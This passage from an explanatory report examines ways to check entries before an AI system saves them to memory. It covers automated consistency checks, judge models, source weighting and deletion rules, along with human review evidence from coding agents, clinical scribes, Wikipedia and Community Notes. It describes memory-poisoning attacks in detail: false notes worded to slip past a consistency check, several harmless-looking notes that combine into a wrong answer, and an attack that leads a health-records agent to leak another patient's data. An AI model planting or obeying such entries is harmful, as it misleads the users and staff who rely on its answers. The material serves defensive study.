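| Combined | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

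The judge is a small model, Qwen3-8B, which is given the proposed entry, its source and a summary of the store. The combined defence adds a filter to the consistency check and the weighting by source. The filter rejects entries whose words and details are too unfamiliar.

The consistency check uses no language model. It compares a proposed entry with trusted entries in the store and computes a risk:

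risk = 0.45 × overlap + 0.35 × mismatch + 0.20 × update

Overlap measures, from 0 to 1, how many words the two entries share. Mismatch is 1 if they give different email addresses, web domains or similar details. Update is 1 if the new entry contains wording such as "replace" or "switch". The check rejects a new entry if its risk is above 0.58 when compared with any trusted entry.

This check works well against an entry that redirects the system to a new address, but in the staff assistant it could reject true entries and save false ones. Suppose finance raises the UK hotel limit and the assistant proposes the note "Update: staff may book a room up to £130 a night without prior approval". If the note's overlap with the old £120 policy is 0.9, its risk is 0.405 + 0.2 = 0.605, and the check rejects it even though it is true. The false note about Berlin contains no update wording and shares fewer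 words with the policy. If its overlap is 0.4, its risk is 0.18, and the check saves it.

Two of the defences were barely tested for whether they reduce accuracy when there is no attack, even though the last column of the table seems to show almost no loss. Gao and colleagues measured this accuracy with only background entries in the store, and the consistency check and the filter for unfamiliar entries skip those. The 93.7% for the consistency check and the 93.8% for the combined defence therefore don't show how often either would reject a true new entry. The judge did check background entries, so its 93.8% is better evidence. Even so, the researchers aimed to set adjustable cut-offs so that 85% of legitimate entries would pass, which means about one in seven would be rejected.

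In a control experiment, Gao and colleagues tested a rule that rejects every new entry. They removed a fact that the system needed from the background and sent it later as a legitimate update. Only 3.7% of replies matched the attacker's target, a lower rate than any real defence achieved, but the system answered just 2.2% of the questions that depended on the update. They give no figures on this test for the other defences, which is the comparison a company would most need when choosing one.

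A program scored the replies by matching words. On a sample of 800 replies, it almost always agreed with people about which were clearly right and which clearly followed the attacker. But it labelled as corrupted 63 replies that people had found ambiguous, so the corruption rates may be somewhat too high. The researchers finalised the test cases before running the defences, whereas a real attacker could keep rewording an entry until it passed.

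### Harm that no single entry contains

Suppose the staff assistant proposes three notes over two months:

- "Trade-fair cities have their own hotel limit."
- "The trade-fair limit is £180 a night."
- "Berlin is a trade-fair city."

Each of the three notes is plausible, and none gives a hotel limit for Berlin. If the higher limit applies only during a fair, each is also close to the truth. But when an employee asks about Berlin in a week with no fair, a search can return all three, and the assistant will combine them and answer £180.

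A single note can also have no effect until months after it is checked. "In December, hotel bookings don't need a manager's approval" reads like a routine seasonal rule. If it is false, the harm begins in December.

In both examples, the harm depends on what question an employee later asks and which other entries the search returns alongside this one. Neither is known when the check runs. A better checker can judge more accurately whether an entry is true or suspicious, but it still lacks this information.

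A human reviewer who sees one entry at a time faces the same limit. Knowing the company helps, since a travel manager might remember that the December rule does not exist. The three notes about trade fairs are harder to catch, particularly if they reach different people or arrive weeks apart. The benchmark built by Gao and colleagues gives some idea of the difficulty. People vetted 2,575 candidate cases and kept only those whose planted text looked harmless. They rejected 1,007, most of them single false entries, which were often too obvious. The vetters were not approving entries for a live store, so this does not measure how well reviewers would do, but the remaining cases all looked innocent to a person who knew they were attacks.

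The results show a real limit, but a less severe one than Gao and colleagues' phrase "structural blind spots" suggests. The consistency check fits their account. It removed about 90% of the corruption from single false entries, but only 56% when several entries worked together and 64% when the harm depended on a later situation. The judge removed 73% of the corruption from single entries and 75% when the harm depended on a later situation. An entry that states the situation that triggers it gives a careful reader something to question. The judge did clearly worse only when several entries worked together, removing 57% of the corruption.

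Showing the checker related entries can partly address the problem. A program or person who sees the two existing notes on trade fairs alongside the third can assess what the three imply together. This takes more reading, and the check still doesn't cover entries that arrive later.

### Rejecting good entries

Both studies started from errors that a program could identify because it had the right answer or had planted the false one. Most notes that a system takes from conversations don't come with a right answer to check against. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) asked whether language models can tell which notes the conversation supports. They took 400 unedited notes that AI systems had written from two sets of long conversations. They could label 391 of the notes, and found that the conversations supported 313 and did not support the other 78.

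One note says that a woman named Sharon Brown is actively building a sports academy with the support of her social network. In the conversation, she only hopes to start one, and a separate passage describes her network as supportive in general. The system recorded her hope as something she was already doing and linked it to her network's support, though nobody had connected the two. The £180 note was wrong in a similar way, even though all the information behind it was true.

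Three models checked all the notes. In the most thorough version of the check, the model received both the passages that the note cited and passages from earlier in the conversation, and it checked each relation and qualification in the note. The counts below are calculated from the rates that Liu and Zhao report.

| Checker | Unsupported notes caught, of 78 | Supported notes rejected, of 313 | False admission rate |
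| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 19.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 18 | 29 | 17.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32 | 19 | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 8 | 18.4% |

Across all the versions tested, the models admitted between 59% and 90% of the unsupported notes. Qwen also rejected more good notes than bad ones.

The value of such a check depends on how much harm a false note does. Suppose the system uses every saved note once and abstains when it has none, and that a true note earns 1 point while a false one loses c points. Gemma's check then gains 32c points by catching false notes and loses 19 by rejecting true ones, so it raises the score if c is above 0.6. Qwen's check raises the score only if c is above 1.6. At c = 4, even Qwen's check adds 43 points over the 391 notes. A weak check can therefore be worthwhile for notes about spending limits, where errors do more harm, but a nuisance for minor preferences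 such as morning trains.

The assumption that the system abstains when it has no note is important. Liu and Zhao gave three models the correct note, a distorted version or no note, and asked a question that required the information. Compared with the correct note, a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and a missing one raised it by 93 to nearly 100 points. The higher failure rate does not make a missing note worse, because a model without the information can hardly succeed but can still abstain, whereas a model with a distorted note has no reason to.

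The check rejected fewer good notes when the checker had access to more of the conversation. In the two sets, 43% and 51% of the notes lacked enough support in the passages they cited, but earlier parts of the conversation supplied the missing support for about 60% of those. Gemma kept 58% of these valid but poorly cited notes when given only the cited passages, and 96% when given the wider history. A human reviewer shown one quoted sentence as the source would probably reject valid notes too.

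Giving the models more history did not make them better at catching unsupported notes. Gemma accepted 77% of these notes with the longer history, up from 67%, and adding the closer check of relations lowered this to 59%. Longer passages contain more facts that match parts of a note, which can make an invented connection look established. In a separate test with constructed examples, Liu and Zhao spread plausible facts over several passages that did not support the relation between those facts. Qwen caught only 9% of the false notes with an overall judgement and 11% when it checked each requirement.

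The other feature is the number of details the checker must confirm. Liu and Zhao left valid notes unchanged but asked the checker to confirm four additional true statements. Llama's acceptance rate fell from 97% to 36% and Gemma's from 93% to 3%, while Qwen's barely changed. Some decline is expected, since a checker that wrongly doubts each true statement 5% of the time, and must confirm all five to accept a note, would accept only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of valid notes. Llama and Gemma accepted far fewer, so a longer checklist can make a checker reject most valid notes even if it worked well with a shorter one.

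Approving a note once may also not be enough. Liu and Zhao followed notes through repeated rounds in which a model rewrote and merged them. By the fourth round, Gemma had changed whether an event was described as planned, uncertain or real in 78% of the records, up from 16% when it first wrote them. Other conditions also changed between rounds, so the rewriting may not explain all of the increase. Still, if a company checks new notes but lets a program merge them freely, its employees may end up reading text that nobody approved.

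These results are based on only 78 unsupported notes, and models supplied most of the labels. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of the labels they sampled. The differences between the checkers are more reliable than the small changes between versions of the same check. For example, Qwen admitted 85% of unsupported notes with citations alone and 77% with the most thorough check, a difference that chance could explain.

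### Judging an entry by its source

When it is hard to tell whether an entry is true, a checker can look at where it came from. In *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence*, Zahn and Chana (2026) scored each proposed entry on its source's reputation, the reliability of that type of source, and how much the entry differed from those already stored. They stored entries that scored above a cut-off and put the rest in an archive that searches do not reach.

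The first test used 50 entries, 10 true and 40 false. When all 50 were stored, the system answered 13.3% of questions correctly. Checking entries before saving them reduced the store to about 13, including all 10 true ones, and raised accuracy to 100%.

This result is less impressive than it looks because Zahn and Chana gave the true entries reputable sources and the false ones poor sources, so the labels matched the truth by design. Accuracy was still 100% when they used only the source-type label, but fell to 58% when they used only the entry's age. They averaged over three runs of a very small test set, and the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote and judged the answers.

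Zahn and Chana then ran a larger test with 73 facts from Wikipedia and 292 false statements, in which accuracy rose from 85.2% to 98.1%. Dropping the label for the type of source lowered it only to 96.4%. They take this to mean that the method does not depend on a label that gives away the answer. But the reduced version kept the reputation score, which may well also have separated the Wikipedia facts from the false statements.

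Checking entries by source is harder for the staff assistant, because the £180 note, a correct note about itemised receipts and a correct note about an employee's preferred trains all come from staff chats. The check would have to admit all three or none. It could still usefully separate chats from documents the finance team publishes, which is roughly what a company does when it bars chat notes from the shared store.

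Archiving rejected entries is a good idea in any case, because someone can later restore an entry that the check wrongly rejected. A mistake then causes a delay instead of a permanent loss, so a company can use a stricter cut-off, provided that somebody looks through the archive.

Trust scores can also depend on an entry's content and how well it works. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes two defences for an agent that answers questions about health records and uses one memory for all clinicians. The first screens user inputs and the agent's outputs, using keyword rules, a model's judgement and checks on the agent's code. The second gives each memory entry a trust score, based partly on running the entry's code again in isolation. The score falls as the entry ages, and the agent ignores entries whose scores are too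 low.

Both defences depend on where the cut-off is set. Sunil and colleagues found that a strict cut-off can block every entry, which has the same effect as the reject-everything rule, while a loose one misses subtle attacks. Gao and colleagues tested adapted versions of both defences in their benchmark, where 30.8% of replies were still corrupted with input screening and 27.3% with memory-record cleaning. Their simpler consistency check did better, at 20.1%, but it had the advantage of not having to examine the background entries.

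Trusting records less as they age makes sense for a planted record that nobody has noticed, but it also lowers trust in old records that are still correct, such as the staff assistant's 2024 mileage rate.

Sunil and colleagues also found that legitimate records already in the store can protect it. Their attack was meant to make the agent return another patient's data. It succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B when the memory was empty, but 7% and 0% when the memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about the patient in question. The search tended to return the legitimate records, and the agent followed their example. The experiment covered only one pair of patients, so the exact rates mean little.

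A large memory gives less protection if its contents are about other subjects. Gao and colleagues tested two existing memory systems, Mem0 and MemGPT, with up to 500 background entries, about 90% of which came from other fields. At 500 entries, between 39% and 44% of replies were still corrupted when Mem0 combined keyword and embedding search, compared with about 21% when it used embedding search alone. In the staff assistant example, many notes on expenses would not make the Berlin question safe. Storing the correct overseas policy would probably help, because it would compete with the false note.

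### Saved procedures

A faulty procedure can do more damage than a false fact, so it would be useful to know whether checking procedures helps. In *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark of saved procedures for agents, curated procedures raised the share of tasks that agents completed by 16.2 percentage points, while procedures that the models wrote for themselves gave no average benefit. These results suggest that checking helps, but they may not settle the question.

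But this comparison varies who wrote the procedures, so it doesn't isolate the effect of approval. A curated procedure can contain knowledge that the model lacked, such as which expense category the finance department wants for an overseas hotel. If the model never writes that down, no reviewer can approve it. To test approval, researchers would have to have someone reject the bad procedures from a set that models wrote, then compare agents using the remaining procedures with agents using the full set.

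The zero average is weak evidence of how that experiment would turn out. If none of the procedures a model writes has any effect, approval cannot help. If half of them add 10 points to the tasks they cover and the other half subtract 10, the average is also zero, but a perfect reviewer who rejected the harmful half would raise it to 5 points. A reviewer who corrects a procedure instead of just rejecting it becomes one of its authors, which makes the result for curated procedures more relevant.

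The best evidence on checking still comes from Xiong and colleagues' agent for health records, because the entries it saves contain code that it reuses. The perfect check had a large effect, though only on a task where the agent was wrong most of the time.

### Checks at other moments

A company can also act after an entry is saved, by giving less weight to doubtful sources when searching, checking entries when someone asks a question, or deleting entries that turn out to be bad.

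In Gao and colleagues' version of weighting by source, the program multiplies an entry's search score by 1.0 if it belongs to the original background, 0.7 if it came from a user, 0.4 if it came from a tool and 0.3 if it came from another agent. The program then gives the model the three highest-scoring entries. This barely reduced the corruption rate for single false entries, from 45.4% to 43.7%, but when an attack needed several entries, the rate fell from 51.7% to 17.0%. The difference makes sense, because an attack that needs several entries fails if any one of them drops out of the top three. A single false entry that closely matches the question can stay in the top three even after its score is cut sharply. The Berlin note would probably stay there, since nothing else in the store mentions Berlin.

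When entries are checked at the moment of use, the question is known and the relevant entries have been retrieved together, so the three trade-fair notes could be compared. But this takes more computation. Zahn and Chana had a model rate each of eight retrieved entries before answering, which took nine model calls per question instead of one. The table shows the accuracy of each approach when the proposed entries contained eight false facts for every true one.

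| Subject of the facts | No check | Check when saving | Check when answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia topics | 72.6% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| Research newer than the model's training | 45.2% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| Invented drug measurements | 32.0% | 96.6% | 80.2% |

The check when answering did almost as well as the check when saving on Wikipedia topics, where the model could recognise false statements from its own knowledge, but it fell behind on subjects the model knew nothing about. It can also choose only among the entries that the search returns, so if false entries fill all eight places, it cannot recover the true one. The comparison somewhat favours the check when saving, because its information about sources matched the truth unusually well, while the check when answering relied on a model's judgement.

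Using both checks gave slightly higher accuracy (98.2%) than either alone on Wikipedia topics with four false facts for each true one. In the 50-entry test, adding the second check lowered accuracy from 100% to 93.8%, because the model rejected some correct facts from a store that was already clean. Each extra check removes some errors but also rejects some correct facts, so it helps only while enough errors remain.

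Deleting bad entries after they are saved works well once someone knows which ones they are. Gao and colleagues removed the planted entries from the store and asked the same questions again. Depending on the kind of attack, between 90.5% and 96.4% of the replies that had matched what the attacker wanted became correct. The experimenters knew what to remove because they had planted the entries. A company usually has to find the bad entries first, and in Munirathinam's comparison of ways to clean a store, detectors that checked only content did poorly.

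Xiong and colleagues tried a rule that deletes a record once the agent has retrieved it at least five times and the average result of those tasks is poor. When the results were scored with the perfect check, the rule raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. The rule can remove a correct record that repeatedly proves to be a bad example for other tasks, a problem that no check at the time of saving would find.

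When the model judged the results, the same rule lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1% and on driving from 37.0% to 34.0%. The model misjudged some results, and the rule then deleted good records. A company that cannot reliably tell good results from bad ones should be more careful about automatic deletion than about automatic screening. Deleting records because the agent rarely used them was much safer. It cut the health-records store from 1,012 records to 302 without lowering accuracy, though it does not remove bad records that the agent uses often.

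Any rule that relies on results also allows some harm before it can work. Under this rule, the assistant would have to use the £180 note for at least five questions before the note could be removed, and somebody would still have to report that the answers were wrong. An employee who books a £180 room may not learn of the mistake until finance rejects her claim a month later.

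## Do human reviewers catch bad entries, and what does review cost?

Wikipedia volunteers have kept most bad edits by new and anonymous users away from readers. But in an experiment with a coding agent, people approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. Whether reviewers catch bad entries seems to depend on how many requests they get and how easy the errors are to see. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as approving commands, encyclopedia edits and draft clinical notes. No experiment covered here planted false entries in an AI system's memory and counted how many a reviewer caught.

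### Choosing what a person should see

A company that can't review every entry might use agreement as a filter. If five agents report the same thing, the program saves it, and if only one does, a person checks it. Qi and colleagues studied why this fails. The five agents may have made the same discovery separately, but they may also have copied one outdated note, received the same prompt, or used the same faulty tool.

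If each agent is three times as likely to report a claim when it is true as when it is false, each independent report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 3. Five independent reports therefore turn even odds into 243 to 1. If four of the agents copied the first, there is only one independent report, and the odds are 3 to 1. Similarly, five saved notes that put the Berlin hotel limit at £180 should count as one if all five employees had read the same wrong answer from the staff assistant, even though the limit would look well supported.

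GovMem, the program that Qi and colleagues built, decides what to do with a proposed memory in four steps:

1. It groups similar observations and keeps a record of where each came from.
2. It estimates how much independent support they give, without counting observations that share a prompt, tool or earlier event as separate votes.
3. It searches for evidence against the claim and checks whether the claim applies as widely as its wording suggests.
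4. It saves the entry, rejects it or sends it to a person.

The researchers tested GovMem on 120 proposed memories from their own project, drawn from reports and 79 recorded runs of AI agents. People judged 67 of the 120 safe to save automatically. The table compares GovMem with simpler rules. Some of its counts were calculated from the published rates.

| Rule | Saved without review | Unsafe among those saved | Sent to a person |
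| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Save everything | 120 | 53 (44.2%) | 0 |
| Check sources and scope | 105 | 39 (37.1%) | 5 (4.2%) |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 72 | 7 (9.7%) | 45 (37.5%) |
| Review everything without independent support | 61 | 2 (3.3%) | 59 (49.2%) |
| GovMem | 31 | 1 (3.2%) | 83 (69.2%) |

GovMem cut the false admission rate from 37.1% to 3.2%, but only by sending more than two thirds of the entries to a person. The rule of reviewing every entry that lacks independent support did about as well with 24 fewer reviews. It also saved 59 of the 67 good entries automatically, compared with 30 for GovMem. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that GovMem does not beat this rule and suggest using GovMem where a company also needs a structured record of the evidence.

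Checking whether an entry's support is independent seems useful. In a subset of 83 entries, people judged 7 of the 46 with independent support as unsafe to save, compared with 31 of the 37 whose support was copied, shared, untrustworthy or of unknown origin.

The sample is too small to rank the last three rules in the table with confidence. GovMem's 3.2% comes from one bad entry, which was in the held-out test data. GovMem saved only nine entries there, so its rate on that data was 11.1%. In a larger test with artificial data, GovMem sent 15.1% of entries to a person and had a false admission rate of 4.0%. But the researchers built that test around the signals GovMem checks for, and on real records it sent more than four times that share to a person.

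All of these rates leave out what happens once an entry reaches a human reviewer. Suppose the reviewer accepts one in five unsafe entries and rejects one in 20 good ones. The reviewer would then accept about 9 of the 46 unsafe entries that GovMem sends for review, and the store would contain about 10 unsafe entries out of 75, or 14%. Under the simpler rule, about 15% of the store would be unsafe. In both cases, most of the unsafe entries would get in through the reviewer, so a company that measured only the automatic part would greatly underestimate its errors.

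### How often two reviewers agree

Qi and colleagues also tested their method on records from SWE-agent and OpenHands, two software engineering agents. They chose 133 proposed memories to stress-test it. An automatic check for evidence of verification had passed 11 of them, GovMem's rule for independent support would have saved 72, and 50 were borderline. Two people labelled every entry as safe to save, unsafe or in need of further review, and the researchers then settled the disagreements. The final labels rejected 114 entries, sent 19 for further review and approved none.

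The rejects included all 11 entries that had passed the automatic check. The check had usually counted routine text as proof, such as a testing tool's standard output or a list of files. The result shows that a program's "verified" label can be worthless, but it doesn't show that agents never write memories worth saving, because the researchers selected suspicious cases.

Before the disagreements were settled, the two reviewers had given the same label to 78 of the 133 entries, or 58.6%. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. If two people each rejected most entries at random, they would often reject the same one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

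κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The reviewers agreed on 58.6% of the entries, and the reported kappa of 0.208 implies that they would have agreed on about 47.8% by chance. Their agreement therefore exceeded chance by about 10.8 percentage points, roughly a fifth of the 52.2 points between chance and perfect agreement.

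That is low, but most of the disagreements were about whether to reject a suspicious entry or review it further. Both choices keep the entry out for the time being, and the reviewers never agreed that an entry was safe to save. The disagreement matters more for workload, because every "needs review" label means somebody has to look again. A narrower question may also be easier to agree on. Liu and Zhao's human reviewers, who judged only whether a conversation supported a note, rarely disagreed with the labels they checked, though they had those labels to go by.

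Qi and colleagues found that fewer unsafe entries were saved automatically, but they did not test whether agents then made fewer mistakes. They had written 35 tasks to test whether false memories change an agent's later judgements, but had not run them.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Coding agents ask for approval far more often than memory systems do, so they provide better data on how people respond. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests to run a command or take a similar action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

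The 97% approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands. A reviewer who rejects 3% at random approves 97% but catches only about 3% of the dangerous ones. Researchers need to know which commands were dangerous to tell careful reviewers from careless ones.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work, so they do push back on some requests. A plan is easier to have an opinion about than a single command. But a user may reject a safe plan because she wants something else, so we can't attribute the difference between 39% and 3% to care alone.

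Users' changes to their settings are better evidence that frequent prompts wear them down. About half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. About 62% of users had bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. If a company asks employees to approve every note, many of them will probably look for a way to turn the requests off.

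Anthropic then ran an experiment in which it did know which request was bad. It hired 1,053 testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary request on screen with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

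Anthropic's automatic check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked and stopped only 6 that it allowed. Using both would have caught 943 of the 1,053, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. A human check therefore adds little if the person misses nearly everything that the automatic check misses.

The study supports a change Anthropic was making to its own product, and Anthropic does not report how often auto mode blocks safe commands. The testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing at stake, so they may have been less careful than an engineer protecting a company's database. Anthropic also does not report whether it assigned the position of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, some of the fall from 17% to 5% may reflect differences between people who saw many requests and people who saw few. Even so, 13.6%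 is so low that these problems would have to be very large for the testers to count as reliable reviewers.

Memory entries may be easier to review than commands in one way and harder in another. A finance reviewer who reads proposed notes on Monday morning isn't in the middle of another task, and no agent is waiting for her. But a wrong entry such as "Hotel limit in Berlin: £180 a night" looks fine until she reads the conversation behind it, whereas a command that deletes a database looks dangerous right away. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

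### Doctors who sign AI drafts

Medicine has a closer equivalent to approving a memory. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts a clinical note, which the doctor has to check and sign before it enters the patient's record. A mistake the doctor misses can mislead every doctor who later reads the note.

Some mistakes are easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes Dutch drafts in which pantoprazole, a drug for stomach acid, became *plantenzorg*, or "plant care", and nebivolol, a heart drug, became a statement that the patient reported no fun. Another draft said "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had described their cancer history to the cardiologist. This error is more worrying because it would look normal in a medical record, as the £180 note would in a travel policy. *Beyond human ears*, a commentary on the risks of AI scribes, cites hallucination rates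 of around 1–3% but warns that studies define hallucination differently.

The value of approval depends on how many errors remain after the doctor signs a note, but studies of AI scribes often can't show this. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. They checked 356 of them for errors and rated how much harm each error could do if left uncorrected. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also relied on clinicians to audit their own notes. These clinicians considered the scribe safe as long as someone examined every note, because it occasionally invented or omitted things. Both studies count only the errors that clinicians noticed, so they miss any that a doctor overlooked and left in the patient's record.

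A second, independent reader makes it possible to estimate how many errors both readers missed. Suppose the doctor finds 20 errors in a sample of notes, another clinician finds 25, and 10 errors are on both lists. The second clinician found half of the doctor's 20, so she probably found about half of all the errors, which puts the total at about 50. Together they found 35, leaving about 15. The true number missed is likely to be higher, since an error plausible enough to get past one reader will often get past the other. A company could do the same with a sample of its approved notes.

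Doctors also review AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and there is more research here on the time and effort that review takes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts. In live trials, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit almost all of those they used. They often felt less burdened, but measured time savings were inconsistent. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a study at NYU in which drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply, though reviewing and editing might cancel out that gain.

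Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes the tool they built to compare AI drafts with replies from health professionals. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that the drafts often missed clinical context and could add to doctors' editing work.

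Frequent editing shows that clinicians were reading the drafts, but not that they caught the dangerous errors. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, so some of the editing may only have shortened them. Similarly, a reviewer could tidy the wording of the £180 note and leave the figure unchanged.

### Approval before publication on Wikipedia

The best evidence on human approval of entries in a real knowledge store comes from Wikipedia. Some language editions use a system called FlaggedRevs, which holds back edits from new users and people without accounts. Readers see the last approved version of an article until a trusted volunteer accepts, corrects or reverts the new edit. Edits from trusted users appear at once. On German Wikipedia, users gain trusted status automatically after 300 edits, at least 30 of them with comments.

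Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, compared the 12 months before and after 17 editions adopted the system. They tested four predictions:

- Readers would see fewer bad edits.
- Contributors would make better edits, because they knew someone would check them.
- People would contribute less, because their edits no longer appeared immediately.
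- Fewer newcomers would come back.

The researchers counted an edit as bad if another user later reverted it. They fitted each edition's existing trend and looked for a jump or a change of direction when approval began. They expressed each change in standard deviations of that edition's monthly figures, to give small and large editions equal weight.

| Who made the edit | Immediate change in bad edits that readers could see | Immediate change in all edits made |
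| --- | --- | --- |
| People without accounts | −1.78 | −0.63 |
| New account holders, first edits | −1.76 | about 0 |
| Returning account holders | −0.35 (not significant) | −0.29 (not significant) |
| Everyone | −1.27 | −0.32 (not significant) |

The system clearly met its main aim. Visible bad edits fell sharply among people whose edits had to wait for review, but did not change significantly among returning users, most of whose edits probably appeared immediately. Reviewers must have stopped most of the bad edits from the first group before readers saw them. The measure counts only bad edits that someone later reverted, so it can't be used to estimate how often reviewers approved errors that everyone else also missed.

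Approval did not clearly improve the edits people submitted. The share of edits that were reverted stayed about the same in every group, which is evidence against the idea that people take more care when they expect their edits to be checked.

Fears that requiring approval would reduce participation were mostly exaggerated. People without accounts made fewer edits, but new account holders did not. Tran and colleagues say this drop is too uncertain to survive their correction for multiple tests, although its p-value of 0.003 is below their stated cut-off of 0.00625. Newcomers were slightly less likely to return. In the researchers' example, 67% of registered newcomers whose first edit was never published came back before approval was required, and the requirement lowered that by about 2%. The study could have missed effects smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

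The median wait for review of an edit by someone without an account was two hours on German Wikipedia, which has 19,994 users who can review edits, and more than 13 days on Russian Wikipedia, which has 2,422. In April 2017, the Wikimedia Foundation stopped adding the review system to more editions because of technical problems and the cost of staffing it.

The main result should carry over to a staff assistant that makes notes searchable only after a person approves them, because the errors that person catches never reach other employees. The delays should carry over too, and a note about a train strike is useless if it waits 13 days for approval. Editions also saw a burst of reverts in the month they turned the system on, because it sent old edits for review as well. A company that adds approval to an existing memory will face a similar backlog unless it trusts everything already saved.

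The findings about discouraged contributors matter less for machine-written notes, since a program does not write fewer notes when they have to wait. Review will not make its later notes better, though, unless a developer uses the reviewers' decisions to improve the program. Machine-written notes are also harder to review. Much of what Wikipedia's reviewers stop is vandalism, which is often obvious, while a language model's errors usually read as well as its correct notes. And a program can increase the number of notes it proposes far faster than a company can hire people to read them.

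### AI-written notes that people approve

Community Notes, which adds context to misleading posts on X, now combines AI writing with human approval on a large scale. Contributors write short notes with sources, and other contributors rate them. A note appears only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI write notes while only people rate them, and X began admitting AI writers in September 2025.

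Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report results for June 2026 in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). SpaceXAI built the largest AI writer, which proposed 41% of all notes and received 22% of all ratings, but produced 52% of the notes that the public saw. It therefore had nearly four times as many published notes per rating as all other contributors combined.

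The writer achieves this partly by showing people fewer notes that they would probably reject. It estimates which posts are likely to get a successful note, drafts several candidates, and discards weak ones before anyone sees them. It also checks early ratings and deletes notes that are rated poorly. A memory system could filter and withdraw its own proposals in the same way.

X also limits how many notes each AI writer may submit, using what it calls a hit rate:

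hit rate = (helpful − unhelpful) / (helpful + unhelpful + undecided)

A writer's hit rate is the percentage of its notes that raters find helpful minus the percentage they find unhelpful. If raters find 25 of a writer's 100 notes helpful and 5 unhelpful, and reach no decision on 70, its hit rate is 20%. That allows the maximum of 500 notes a day, while a hit rate of 10% allows only 50. Human writers average about 1.4% by the same measure, since 10.4% of their notes are rated helpful and 9.0% unhelpful. The calculation ignores undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so a writer isn't penalised for notes that few people have rated.

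A company could protect its reviewers with a similar limit, letting the assistant propose more notes when reviewers accept a larger share of them. But reviewers who approve everything without reading would also raise the limit. On X, a careless rater has little influence, because a note needs about ten ratings and agreement between people with different views. A company with one finance reviewer has no such protection. Adding enough reviewers to provide it would be expensive, and even on X, 54% of notes without a decision had fewer than ten ratings.

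An outside test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), shows that approval rates can also mislead about quality. From November 2025 to January 2026, Li and Bakker's own AI writer published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The public saw 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones, but the gap may partly reflect how late the AI notes arrived. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes tended to come later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. X's formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

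When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. A slightly larger share of them would also have appeared publicly, but that difference could be due to chance. How well an entry does in review thus depends partly on when it reaches reviewers and how many of them look at it. In a company, entries at the end of a long queue may do worse for the same reason.

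These results show whether raters found notes helpful, not whether the notes were true. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but that study didn't include notes from the current AI writers. Raters can at least see the post a note corrects and open the note's sources.

### The cost of a day's review

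Suppose a large company's assistant proposes 1,000 entries a day, of which 20 are bad. A reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, catches 80% of the bad entries and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones.

Reviewing every entry takes 8.3 hours. The reviewer catches 16 of the 20 bad entries but also rejects 49 of the 980 good ones, so she rejects about three times as many good entries as bad. She accepts 93.5% of all entries, which might look careless to someone who didn't know how few were bad.

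Now suppose a program picks out the riskiest 200 entries, and these include 16 of the 20 bad ones. Reviewing all 200 takes 1.7 hours. The reviewer catches about 13 of the bad entries and rejects only about 9 good ones. About 7 bad entries still get in, because she misses about 3 and never sees the other 4.

| Review | Hours | Bad entries saved | Good entries lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 20 | 0 |
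| All 1,000, catching 80% | 8.3 | 4 | 49 |
| Riskiest 200, catching 80% | 1.7 | 7.2 | 9.2 |
| All 1,000, catching 40% | 8.3 | 12 | 49 |
| Riskiest 200, catching 40% | 1.7 | 13.6 | 9.2 |

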